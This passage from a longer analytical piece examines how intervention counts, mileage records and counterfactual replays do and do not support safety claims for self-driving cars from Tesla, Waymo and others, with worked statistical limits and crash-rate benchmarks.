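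The distinction between driving and advising also gives companies a way to improve their figures. Suppose a driverless fleet gets stuck 50 times a month, and each time a remote driver steers the car out of its lane. The company reports 50 immobilisations. It then changes its software so that a remote assistant can draw a path on a screen for the car to follow by itself. Under a strict reading of the definition, the company now reports none, even though the cars get stuck just as often and still need a person to get them out.

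### Software that recovers by itself

Tesla's software of early 2026 tries to recover from some situations instead of handing control to the driver. Each successful recovery reduces the intervention count by one.

Suppose an older version of a driving system hands control to the driver 100 times in 100,000 miles, and attentive drivers deal with every case safely. A new version handles 80 of these cases safely by itself and hands over in the other 20. The mean distance between interventions rises from 1,000 to 5,000 miles. The system is more capable and the driver has less to do, but the number of crashes is the same because drivers had already prevented them all.

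The change could make supervised driving more dangerous. If the car spends two seconds on an attempt that fails, the driver has two seconds less to act, and at 100 km/h the car covers about 56 metres in that time. If 5 of the 80 attempts failed and the driver then took over late, the log would contain 25 interventions instead of 100, but those 5 could be worse than any of the original handovers. To tell whether the update had helped, an analyst would need to know how many recoveries the car attempted, how many failed, and how much time the driver had left each time.

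### Counts kept by car owners

Because California's disengagement reports excluded Level 2 systems, Tesla owners have kept their own records. The best-known collection is the FSD Community Tracker, named after Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Volunteers enter their drives and mark each takeover as critical or not, and the site calculates the average distance between critical disengagements for each software version. A critical disengagement is roughly one an owner made for safety, such as to avoid a collision or stop the car from running a red light.

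This is close to the second reason in California's old definition and has a similar weakness, because the owner decides what was critical, usually without a replay or a second opinion. If owners called twice as many of the same takeovers critical, the reported distance between critical takeovers would be half as long.

The mix of contributors can also change from one version to the next. Enthusiasts often install new software first, and they may choose different roads or wait longer for the car to correct itself than other owners. The average could then fall as more cautious owners join, even though the software has not changed.

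The tracker is still better than the state's old averages in one respect, because it separates takeovers for safety from those for comfort or navigation and applies the same categories to everyone. A large, lasting improvement among the same contributors would be some evidence that the software needs less help. The tracker's figures are not comparable with the Californian figures for Waymo or Zoox, because those came from trained safety drivers in test cars and used each company's own definition.

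## How much intervention-free driving a safety claim needs

Even when everyone agrees on what to count, a car can, by luck, go a long way without an intervention. Luck matters most when the count is zero or close to it, as in many of the claims that companies and enthusiasts publish. A standard calculation shows how often a car could need an intervention on average and still have a reasonable chance of producing a given record.

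### What a record without events shows

The usual starting point is the Poisson model, in which events happen independently and at a constant average rate. An event can be an intervention, a crash or a death. If the rate is λ per mile, the chance of driving d miles without an event is:

chance of no events = e<sup>−λd</sup>

To find the 95% upper limit on the rate, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for λ. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996:

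95% upper limit on the rate = 2.996 ÷ d, or about 3 ÷ d

The average distance between events could therefore be as short as a third of the distance driven. A car with a rate above the limit would drive that far without an event at most 5 percent of the time. This does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on what people knew about the car beforehand.

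In 2016, Nvidia reported driving 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway without an intervention. That result is compatible with an average of one intervention every 3.3 miles. A car that needed help every 10 miles on average would complete the same drive without help 37 percent of the time.

If a few events have happened, the limit is the rate at which that many or fewer would happen only 5 percent of the time. For one event, solving e<sup>−x</sup>(1 + x) = 0.05, where x = λd, gives x = 4.74. The table applies this method to a test of 10,000 miles.

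| Events | Upper limit on the rate | Simple average (miles per event) | Average could be as short as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 ÷ d | none | 3,338 miles |
| 1 | 4.74 ÷ d | 10,000 | 2,108 miles |
| 2 | 6.30 ÷ d | 5,000 | 1,588 miles |
| 5 | 10.51 ÷ d | 2,000 | 951 miles |
| 10 | 16.96 ÷ d | 1,000 | 590 miles |

With one event, the true average could be less than a quarter of the simple average. With ten events, it could still be about 40 percent shorter.

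An interval with both a lower and an upper limit is better for comparing two records. Zoox's 20 disengagements in California in 2025 give a 95% interval of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement, and Waymo's 174 give about 16,600 to 22,400. The intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the companies, though differences in reporting could.

### The drive from Los Angeles to New York

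*A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* (Hurd, 2026) reports that a Tesla Model S drove 3,081 miles from the Los Angeles area to New York in January 2026 without a human taking over. The trip took 58 hours and 22 minutes, including a little over 10 hours of charging. Taken alone, this trip is compatible with an average of one intervention every 1,028 miles, or every 16 hours of driving.

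The car's owner, Alex Roy, is an investor and a former executive at the self-driving developer Argo AI. He told Hurd that the system had disengaged once, when he accidentally touched the wheel. Excluding that disengagement is reasonable in a test of how much help the car needed, but if it is counted, the limit becomes one disengagement every 650 miles.

Roy had tried before. His *We Set The First Tesla FSD Cannonball Run Record* describes a run from New York to Los Angeles, and *Tesla FSD Cannonball Run 002* describes a second attempt, which he abandoned in a storm 836 miles from the finish.

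| Run | Software version | Miles | Disengagements for charging | Other disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 December 2024 | 12.5.6.4 | 2,833 | 21 | 11 |
| 25–27 December 2024 | 13.2.2 | 1,997 (abandoned) | 8 | 6 |
| January 2026 | 14.2.2.3 | 3,081 | 0 | 1 (accidental) |

Luck alone can't plausibly explain the difference. At the first run's rate of one disengagement every 258 miles, excluding charging, the chance of driving 3,081 miles without any would be less than one in 100,000. The software had very probably improved, although the team may also have intervened less readily.

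The new version is harder to assess because people publicise successful attempts more than failed ones. CleanTechnica's *A Tesla Completes Coast-to-Coast Journey Driving Itself the Whole Way* (2026) describes another owner, David Moss, who reported driving 2,732.4 miles from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, without taking over. If these had been the only two attempts with comparable software, the combined record would be compatible with one intervention every 1,940 miles. But nobody has published a list of failed attempts.

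Suppose ten similar cars had each tried the New York trip and the public heard only that one had succeeded. If each car needed an intervention every 1,028 miles on average, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one would succeed. That chance falls to 5 percent if the average is 584 miles, or 516 miles with 20 attempts. Such selection roughly halves the average distance between interventions that the drive can support, but the drive is still some evidence of a capable system.

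The team's determination to avoid taking over may matter more, and no formula corrects for it. Hurd reports that the others left one member at a rest stop in Pennsylvania and made a 90-minute detour to fetch him without switching the system off. Roy also messaged Hurd about the "CRAZIEST events in snow", during some of which a cautious safety driver might have taken over. In his account of the first run, Roy had criticised developers who improved their figures by encouraging test drivers not to intervene. Hurd (2026) explains in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’* that the software's takeover-recovery feature also activated twice. Without it, there would probably have been at least two handovers.

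In a fairer test, the testers would settle the route, the software and the rules for intervening before the first trip, and would publish every attempt. Ten such trips without an intervention would support a claim of at least 10,000 miles between interventions, on average, on that route.

### Tesla's unsupervised miles

In July 2026, Tesla claimed many more miles for its robotaxi fleet, with more than 380,000 driven unsupervised and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Dividing that distance by three gives an upper limit on the rate of about one notable incident per 127,000 miles.

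The limit is valid only if "notable" has a fixed definition and Tesla recorded every incident that met it. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) describes the claim as covering incidents caused by the vehicles, so the claim leaves out collisions for which Tesla blames someone else. If there had been three such collisions, the limit for all collisions would be one per 49,000 miles.

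"Unsupervised" needs a definition too. Tesla announced in January 2026 that some cars in Austin no longer had safety monitors on board, but Hurd reported that monitors were following them in other cars. If the 380,000 miles include such trips, people were watching the cars for part of that distance.

On 3 September, Tesla announced that the total had reached one million miles. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) called this a sharp increase in six weeks. But Teslarati applies the claim of zero notable incidents only to the period before the July update, and the limit depends on the number of incidents as well as the mileage. If the additional 620,000 miles were also free of notable incidents, the limit would improve to one incident per 334,000 miles. With a single notable incident, it would be one per 211,000 miles.

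The 10 million "autonomous" miles that Tesla announced on 2 December 2026 are even less informative. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla gave no details and that the total might include supervised rides or testing before paid service began. Tesla had supervised miles it could have included, since its July update, quoted by EVwire (2026), lists a San Francisco Bay Area service with a safety driver.

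Suppose 6 million of the miles were supervised and 4 million were not, with no crashes in either group. The unsupervised miles would support an upper limit of one crash per 1.3 million miles for the car driving alone. Dividing all 10 million miles by three would give a limit of one crash per 3.3 million miles, but that limit would not describe the car either alone or with a safety driver.

The growth of the total doesn't show how many of the miles were unsupervised either. If all 10 million were, the fleet must have driven 9 million of them in the 90 days after 3 September, or 100,000 a day. It had averaged about 14,000 a day in the previous six weeks. Kothari cites a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 vehicles by December. With 1,300 vehicles, each would have to drive about 77 miles a day to reach 100,000. That is possible for taxis, but the fleet was presumably smaller for much of the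 period.

### RAND's 275 million miles

The most widely cited calculation of how much driving is enough comes from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. It is the source of the estimate of tens to hundreds of years that Paz and colleagues cited in San Diego. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a separate trial that a car completes without failure with probability R. The confidence C that the car is at least that reliable after n miles without failure is:

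C = 1 − R<sup>n</sup>, so n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so R is 1 minus 0.0000000109. For 95 percent confidence, n is 275 million miles. Dividing 3 by the death rate gives the same result. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed when failures do happen. To estimate a failure rate to within 20 percent with 95% confidence, a company needs about 96 failures. That number is (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for a 95% interval. At the rate of deaths per mile in human driving, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

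| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Rate no higher than the human one, after no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| A rate equal to the human one, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

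The last row gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

By these benchmarks, Tesla's 380,000 miles were too few for any of the three comparisons. Even the optimistic limit of one incident per 127,000 miles is about four times the human rate of one reported crash per 526,000 miles.

Paddock went further in 2016. Automotive Fleet quotes her as saying that even 10 million miles would not allow "statistical conclusions about safety and reliability". Her statement is right for deaths but too strong for crashes. Human drivers would have about 19 reported crashes in 10 million miles at the RAND rate. If a driverless fleet had 11 or fewer over that distance, its operator could claim a lower rate with 95 percent confidence, provided the roads and the reporting were comparable. Tesla's 10 million miles could therefore support a claim about crashes if the company showed that the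 miles were driverless and published every crash.

Fleets have also grown far beyond the 100 cars in RAND's example. Kothari puts Waymo's total at more than 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026. Distances that seemed out of reach in 2016 are now feasible, at least for the simplest test. But Waymo drove most of its miles when it was already carrying passengers, so Kalra and Paddock are still right that a company can't demonstrate a low death rate by test-driving its cars before it releases them.

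#### Why the figure is about crashes and not takeovers

Kalra and Paddock counted deaths, injuries and crashes as failures, not takeovers, though some people quote their 275 million miles as the distance a car must drive without a takeover. A car that often needs help could still have a very low death rate. A claim about takeovers alone needs far less driving. For example, about 30,000 miles without a takeover are enough to show that a car needs help less than once every 10,000 miles.

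The opposite mistake is to count supervised miles towards the 275 million. Suppose a company drives that distance with safety drivers, has no deaths, and records one takeover every 10,000 miles. This is good evidence about the safety of the car and its safety drivers together. To make the same claim for the car alone, the company would have to show that none of the 27,500 takeovers prevented a death.

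### Where the simple model fails

Both the limit for zero events and RAND's calculation assume that future driving will be like the test. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini describes this assumption as "invariance in a system and the way it is used" (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). He still accepts RAND's conclusion that proving enough about safety through accident-free driving alone takes a very long time.

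The assumption of a constant rate is the easiest to relax. If the rate varied during the test but the events were independent, the limit of 3 ÷ d still applies to the average rate over the miles driven. It doesn't apply to the rate at the end of the test or afterwards, which is the rate passengers care about.

Independence matters more, because takeovers can cluster, as they did in San Diego. If they come in groups of five, a drive without takeovers shows only that groups are rare, and the upper limit on the takeover rate becomes 15 ÷ d. For the New York trip, the average distance between takeovers could then be as short as 206 miles instead of 1,028. In a fleet, one software fault can affect hundreds of cars on the same day, so a million miles from a thousand cars may provide less evidence than a million independent miles would.

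Roads and weather can distort the result even more. On Roy's second attempt, the system drove 99.51 percent of the 1,997 miles. Then a storm in Indiana made it almost unusable, and he estimated that the share over the whole trip would have been below 70 percent. Suppose a car needs an intervention every 2,000 miles in good weather and every 10 miles in storms, and that storms make up 5 percent of its driving. Overall, it would average 183 miles between interventions. In a 3,000-mile test in good weather, it would still have a 22 percent chance of needing none. If that happened, the formula would give a limit of one intervention per 1,000 miles.

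Teslarati reported in September that Tesla's unsupervised service ran only from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., so its miles provide little evidence about driving in the middle of the night.

Software rarely stays the same for long enough either. According to Teslarati, the robotaxi fleet was already running early versions of Tesla's next major release, v15. A strict analyst would restart the count at each significant update. If a fleet drove a million miles without an event but the current version drove only the last 100,000, the limit for that version would be one event per 33,000 miles instead of one per 334,000. Restarting avoids false confidence but throws away evidence, since the new version probably shares much with the old one.

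### Using evidence from before the road test

Zhao, Salako and colleagues developed a way to use earlier evidence without exaggerating it in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Their Bayesian method starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible rate. When there are few or no failures, details of the prior that the analyst chose for convenience can determine the answer.

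Conservative Bayesian inference, as they call their method, requires much less. For a claim about deaths, it works like this:

1. The assessor sets an engineering goal ε. In their example it is 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, 100 times better than human drivers.
2. The assessor states a confidence θ, before any road test, that the car meets the goal. Evidence could come from simulation or from a simple backup system that stops the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods.
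3. The method considers every prior distribution that fits these statements, and uses the one that gives the least support to the claim. After a test without deaths, this puts all of θ exactly at the goal and all the remaining doubt just above p, the rate that the company wants to rule out.
4. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence after n miles without a death:

confidence = θe<sup>−εn</sup> ÷ (θe<sup>−εn</sup> + (1 − θ)e<sup>−pn</sup>)

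Solving this for 95 percent confidence gives:

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

If p is the human death rate, the miles needed are as follows. Zhao and colleagues give the results for 10 and 90 percent, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

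Strong prior evidence can therefore reduce RAND's figure by three quarters, while weak evidence raises it. In the last row, the company is already 95 percent sure that its car is 100 times safer than a human driver, so it needs no road test to be 95 percent sure that the car is at least as safe as one. The argument then depends entirely on whether the earlier confidence was justified, and even 90 percent confidence in such an ambitious goal is hard to justify with evidence gathered before road testing. The method makes this prior confidence explicit but can't provide the evidence for it.

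No amount of death-free driving can support a claim that the death rate is below the goal, because the assessor never stated any belief about lower rates. A death also greatly increases the number of miles the method requires. After one death, supporting a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 3.88 billion miles with 90 percent prior confidence, compared with 1.15 billion in a Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all rates as equally likely.

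Less demanding claims require only short distances. The formula requires about 830 miles without a failure to show a rate below one failure per 1,000 miles, given 90 percent prior confidence that the vehicle meets a goal of one per 10,000. RAND's method requires about 3,000 miles. A claim like this could suit a slow vehicle on a farm or in a factory.

#### A new city or a new version

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to cars that move to another city or receive new software. The assessor also states a confidence φ that the new situation is no more dangerous than the old one. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in the first city, enough to support the claim there. If φ is 100 percent, the claim holds in the second city without further driving. If φ is 99 percent, the car needs about 19 million more miles in the second city, and if φ is 80 percent, it needs about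 170 million more.

Those 170 million miles are more than the car would have needed if the assessor had started in the second city with the same 90 percent confidence that the car met its goal. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor has no such direct confidence for the second city, only a weaker belief that the car is no worse there than in the first. This method is a compromise between restarting the count after each update and ignoring the update, but a small doubt about an update can add tens of millions of miles to the driving required.

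### Why a falling rate is not enough

Another approach is to model the change itself. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* does this for disengagements in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Over the two years, the four companies had these overall rates:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
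| Waymo | 2,710,136 | 224 | 12,099 |
| Cruise | 1,278,661 | 154 | 8,303 |
| Pony AI | 190,871 | 43 | 4,439 |
| Zoox | 97,780 | 58 | 1,686 |

The study replaces the constant rate with one that can change over time. For each car on each day:

expected disengagements = underlying rate on that day × miles driven by the car

This separates any trend in the underlying rate from changes in mileage. The companies reported mileage only by month, so the researchers spread it evenly across the days of each month.

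They used several formulas for the underlying rate. In the Musa-Okumoto model, which engineers commonly use for software faults, the rate can only fall:

rate after t days = starting rate ÷ (1 + at)

If a car starts with one disengagement every 5,000 miles and a is 0.01, the average distance between disengagements doubles to 10,000 miles after 100 days and reaches 20,000 after 300. Because this formula may impose a pattern on the data, the researchers also fitted flexible curves called splines, which let the disengagement rate rise as well as fall. Another model allows some cars to have persistently higher rates than others. These models describe past testing better than a single average does.

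With the same numbers, the Musa-Okumoto formula predicts one disengagement every 187,500 miles after ten years, but it doesn't account for what the engineers do in that time. The apparent trend can also depend on where it starts. Elon Musk praised the "exponential" improvement of Tesla's software, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that the rise to 724 highway miles per disengagement looked much more linear if measured from a later point in the development of version 12.5.

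Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted models of this type to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. They consider the forecasts useful for planning tests but warn against using them to decide whether a car is safe. Disengagements depend on the safety driver as well as the car, and a falling trend doesn't guarantee that every update is an improvement. A forecast made just after an update is still based on how earlier versions behaved, so it can't reflect a new fault until failures start to appear.

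For takeovers this may happen within days, but deaths are much rarer. If an update raised a fleet's death rate from one per 100 million miles to one per 10 million, the fleet would drive 10 million miles on average before the first death, and the forecast would seem accurate until then.

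## Whether fewer interventions mean fewer crashes

Because crashes are rare, people often use takeovers as a substitute for them. If a car needs half as many interventions per mile as it did last year, they conclude that it would also crash about half as often if it drove alone. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. Interventions mark dangerous failures of the driving system.
2. A stable share of those failures would have ended in a crash if nobody had stepped in.
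3. That share is the same for different systems and doesn't change over time.

If all three hold, the conversion is simple:

crashes per mile without help = interventions per mile × share that would have become crashes

With one intervention every 10,000 miles and a share of 2 percent, a car would crash once every 500,000 miles on its own.

Fewer interventions are the best evidence of fewer crashes when a single developer tests on the same roads, with the same trained safety drivers and the same instructions about when to take over. If takeovers then halve within a few months, the most likely explanation is that the car makes fewer of the mistakes that worry its drivers, some of which would have caused crashes. Song and colleagues cite some support for this from California's early reports, in which the monthly number of disengagements started by the cars closely followed the number started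 by their drivers. This suggests that drivers were reacting to real difficulties and not only because they were nervous, although both numbers would also rise in any month with more driving.

The law firm Fenwick reports that even Waymo, which usually ranked near the top, said its disengagement rate "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology.

### How mild failures hide severe ones

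The share of failures that would become crashes depends on how severe they are, and a software update can change the mix of mild and severe failures. As an invented example, suppose that without intervention, a crash would follow 0.1 percent of mild failures, such as driving slightly off-centre, 10 percent of moderate failures, and 80 percent of severe ones, such as failing to detect a red light. Suppose also that the safety driver catches every failure and never intervenes needlessly.

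| Software | Mild, moderate and severe failures per 100,000 miles | Miles between interventions | Crashes per million miles without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 95, 4, 1 | 1,000 | 13.0 |
| Most mild failures fixed | 5, 4, 1 | 10,000 | 12.1 |
| The same, with one new severe failure | 5, 4, 2 | 9,091 | 20.1 |
| Original with only the severe failure fixed | 95, 4, 0 | 1,010 | 5.0 |

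Fixing most of the mild failures makes the mean distance between interventions (MDBI) ten times as long but reduces crashes by only 7 percent. Before the fixes, 1.3 percent of interventions prevented a crash. An analyst who applied that share to the updated car would predict 1.3 crashes per million miles, about a ninth of the true number.

If the update also introduces one new severe failure, the MDBI is still nine times its original length, but the car crashes 55 percent more often. Fixing only the original severe failure prevents 62 percent of the crashes but lengthens the MDBI by 1 percent.

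Developers can produce this pattern without meaning to. Frequent failures supply the most data, and engineers can quickly check whether a fix has worked. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 miles produces only about ten examples in a million miles. A team can avoid the pattern by ranking failures by severity, but its MDBI may then hardly improve even as the car becomes much safer.

### One accident per 178 disengagements

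The best-known figure linking takeovers to crashes comes from *Autonomous vehicles’ disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018), an analysis of California's early reports. According to Ward, it found an average of one accident per 178 disengagements. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* counts 5,326 disengagements in the state's database from September 2014 to January 2017. If Favarò and colleagues used the same total, their figure corresponds to about 30 accidents.

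The ratio of 178 disengagements per accident can't be used to predict how often a car would crash without a safety driver. For a car with one disengagement every 10,000 miles, it would give one crash every 1.78 million miles. But the accidents in the ratio happened with a safety driver on board, so it leaves out the crashes that safety drivers prevented, which are the ones that matter for a car driving alone.

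Suppose a safety driver takes over 178 times and prevents a crash each time. Another motorist also rear-ends the car once while it waits at a traffic light. The record shows one crash and 178 disengagements, but without the safety driver there would have been 179 crashes.

Accidents like the one at the traffic light were common. Of the 168 Californian crashes that Song and colleagues studied, 62 percent were rear-end collisions, and the self-driving car was standing still in 41 percent. About three quarters involved no disengagement.

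Song and colleagues cite a similar figure, that 0.8 percent of disengagements led to crashes, which also seems to mix unrelated events. It comes from an analysis of 42 crashes from 2014 to 2016, about ten of which (23 percent) involved a disengagement. Companies had reported more than 5,000 disengagements by January 2017, and 42 is 0.8 percent of 5,250. The 0.8 percent therefore appears to be all 42 crashes divided by all disengagements, even though most of the crashes didn't involve one. Counting only the ten that did gives roughly one crash per 500 disengagements, or 0.2 percent.

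The ratio of disengagements to crashes wasn't stable either. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, a study of an automated shuttle, cites a later analysis by Boggs and colleagues of 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes in California. That is 1,289 disengagements per crash, about seven times as many as in the earlier data. Reporting practices probably explain much of the change, since takeovers are unlikely to have become seven times less dangerous in a few years, and Apple for a time reported practically every takeover.

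The share also appears to differ between companies. From December 2017 to November 2019, Cruise's cars drove 8,303 miles per disengagement and Waymo's drove 12,099. If disengagements had been equally dangerous at both companies, Cruise would have crashed about one and a half times as often per mile as Waymo. But according to Song and colleagues, Cruise had 67 crashes per million test miles from 2015 to 2019, about four and a half times Waymo's 15. Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco and Waymo mainly in Santa Clara County, so the streets may account for much of the difference.

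### Replaying what the safety driver prevented

Counterfactual replay addresses the missing crashes directly by simulating the drive without the takeover. The most detailed public example is by Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. The team, all Waymo employees, examined 6.1 million miles of supervised driving around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019. The roads had speed limits of up to 45 mph. For each disengagement, they proceeded as follows:

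1. They gave the driving software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data. They used the version that had been running at the time, so that later improvements couldn't affect the result.
2. They simulated the car's path for the next few seconds and checked whether it overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users.
3. If it did, they replaced the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would try to avoid the collision.
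4. If the two still touched, they estimated the severity from the speed, the angle and the type of road user.

The third step is necessary because people react to what a car does. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that slows for a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the replay the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind drives into it because its driver had no reason to brake in reality. If the car had kept slowing on the road, that driver would probably have braked too.

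Waymo's models assume that people respond when something violates their expectations, after a certain reaction time and within the limits of human braking and steering. Waymo calibrated the models with data from real collisions and near-collisions, but they are proprietary, so outsiders can't check them.

The models also produce only one response to each situation, whereas real drivers vary. Suppose that in 100 similar takeovers the other driver has to react within 1.5 seconds to avoid a collision. A model with a reaction time of 1.2 seconds predicts no collisions, but if one in ten real drivers needs longer than 1.5 seconds, about ten collisions would occur. A model with a reaction time of 1.6 seconds would overestimate the number, predicting 100. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that a range of responses is possible but chose a single one for simplicity.

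Sometimes the team had to judge a person's condition. In one case, a vehicle was driving the wrong way in the Waymo car's lane late at night. The team assumed that the other vehicle's driver was too impaired or tired to react. In the replay, the Waymo car stopped and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph.

The method would also miss a crash caused by someone swerving to avoid the car, because the team modelled human reactions only where the first simulation showed an overlap. Schwall and colleagues call the results "informative, but not definitive".

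#### What the takeovers prevented

Replay predicted contact after 27 disengagements. The cars also had 20 real contacts, one of them during the 65,000 driverless miles that the study added. In two of the 20, a safety driver had taken over before the contact, and the replay showed that the impact would have been worse without the takeover. The team counted those two by their simulated outcomes, which gives 18 real and 29 simulated contacts.

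| Severity | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
| Minor injury possible, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| Minor injury possible, airbag deployed in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| More severe | 0 | 0 |

The safety drivers seem to have prevented the more severe contacts in particular. An injury was possible in 13 of the 29 simulated contacts (45 percent) but in only 4 of the 18 real ones (22 percent). The most severe event in the study, in which another vehicle turned left across the Waymo car's path, was also simulated.

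The takeovers also changed the type of crash. The real contacts included 14 rear-end collisions and only one angled collision, the type in which vehicles cross or turn at an intersection. Replay added 14 angled collisions and 2 rear-end ones. An engineer who looked only at the real crashes would have concluded that the main problem was other motorists hitting the car from behind. Angled collisions account for 24 percent of fatal crashes on comparable American roads, and rear-end collisions for 5 percent.

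Replay also shows how much the share of dangerous takeovers depends on what counts as a disengagement. Schwall and colleagues count any exit from autonomous mode, and they report no simulated contact in more than 99.9 percent of disengagements. Since the 27 contacts were less than 0.1 percent of the total, there were more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. In California, where the definition was narrower, Waymo reported 110 disengagements in 1.45 million miles that year, according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*. That is one every 13,182 miles.

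Other replays produced a much higher share. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl, mention simulations by Google and Waymo in which about one in five reported manual disengagements would have led to a collision. This is compatible with the share below 0.1 percent because reported manual disengagements exclude routine ones. The share of disengagements that would lead to a collision therefore depends on which disengagements are counted.

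The larger share doesn't apply well elsewhere either. If it applied to all of Waymo's California disengagements in 2019, the company's cars would have had about 15 collisions per million miles without their safety drivers. In Arizona, replay showed that safety drivers had prevented only 4.4 contacts per million miles. Different streets and the disengagements that the cars started themselves could each explain some of that gap.

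### A conversion from June 2026

Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, nevertheless convert Waymo's disengagements into crashes. They start with one disengagement per 60,000 miles in 2023 and assume that 2 to 8 percent of critical disengagements would have led to a collision. Dividing 60,000 by these shares gives one potential crash every 750,000 to 3 million miles. They conclude that this rate is lower than human drivers' 2.1 crashes per million miles.

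The arithmetic is correct, but the share has weak support. Chen and colleagues attribute it to "industry estimates" based on Waymo's replay data, without naming who made the estimates or how many disengagements they covered. Other published shares would give very different answers:

| Share that would become crashes | Miles per crash at one disengagement per 60,000 miles |
|---|---|
| 20% (reported manual disengagements) | 300,000 |
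| 8% | 750,000 |
| 2% | 3 million |
| 0.1% (upper limit for all disengagements) | 60 million |

The last row combines a share with the wrong kind of disengagement, which gives one contact per 60 million miles. The 0.1 percent share belongs with Waymo's broad definition, under which there was a disengagement at least every 226 miles. Together, those figures give one contact per 226,000 miles. Chen and colleagues risk a milder form of this mistake, because they apply a share for critical disengagements to all reported ones.

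The 60,000-mile figure is also doubtful. The paper lists 7,139,492 autonomous miles for Waymo in California's 2023 disengagement data, and a page later it cites a study of 7.14 million miles that Waymo drove with passengers and no safety driver. The match suggests that the table mistakenly uses the driverless total. If so, the calculation divides miles on which nobody could take over by the number of takeovers on other drives.

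The comparison with human drivers also mixes different kinds of crash. A simulated collision can be a slight touch, like most of the contacts in Waymo's study, whereas the human rate covers crashes reported to the police. The estimate leaves out crashes in which no one would have intervened, such as when the car is hit from behind at a red light.

The range includes a later measurement by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which found that Waymo's driverless cars had one crash serious enough to report to the police about every 780,000 miles. This only weakly supports the method, because the range is wide enough to include other outcomes too. For example, Waymo's cars had one crash with a reported injury about every 1.5 million miles, which is also within the range.

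### Crash rates without a driver

Crashes in driverless miles can be counted directly, without estimating them from interventions, because no safety driver is there to prevent them. Waymo's 2020 study included only 65,000 driverless miles, with one crash. That was consistent with a true rate anywhere from one crash every 12,000 miles to one every 2.6 million miles.

By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles in five urban areas, according to Waymo's online safety data. The company compares its crashes per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas:

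| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These rates include crashes that were the other driver's fault. For the last row, Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts, which implies about 3 instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent.

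The newest peer-reviewed study that Waymo lists, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers the first 56.7 million of these miles. According to Waymo's summary, the cars had 92 percent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, 82 percent fewer with injured cyclists, and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. In the 2026 data, the reductions are 93, 86 and 96 percent. They are at least as large as before, over almost five times the mileage, though the newer figures haven't been peer-reviewed.

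Waymo's cars have improved on human drivers least in rear-end collisions. They had 88 in which someone reported an injury, compared with 169 expected from human drivers. This fits the pattern of the early tests, since a car can do little to stop another driver from running into it.

#### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo's analysts calculate a benchmark crash rate by dividing the number of police-reported crashes in the counties where the company's cars operate by official estimates of the miles driven there. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have higher crash rates. The resulting benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading.

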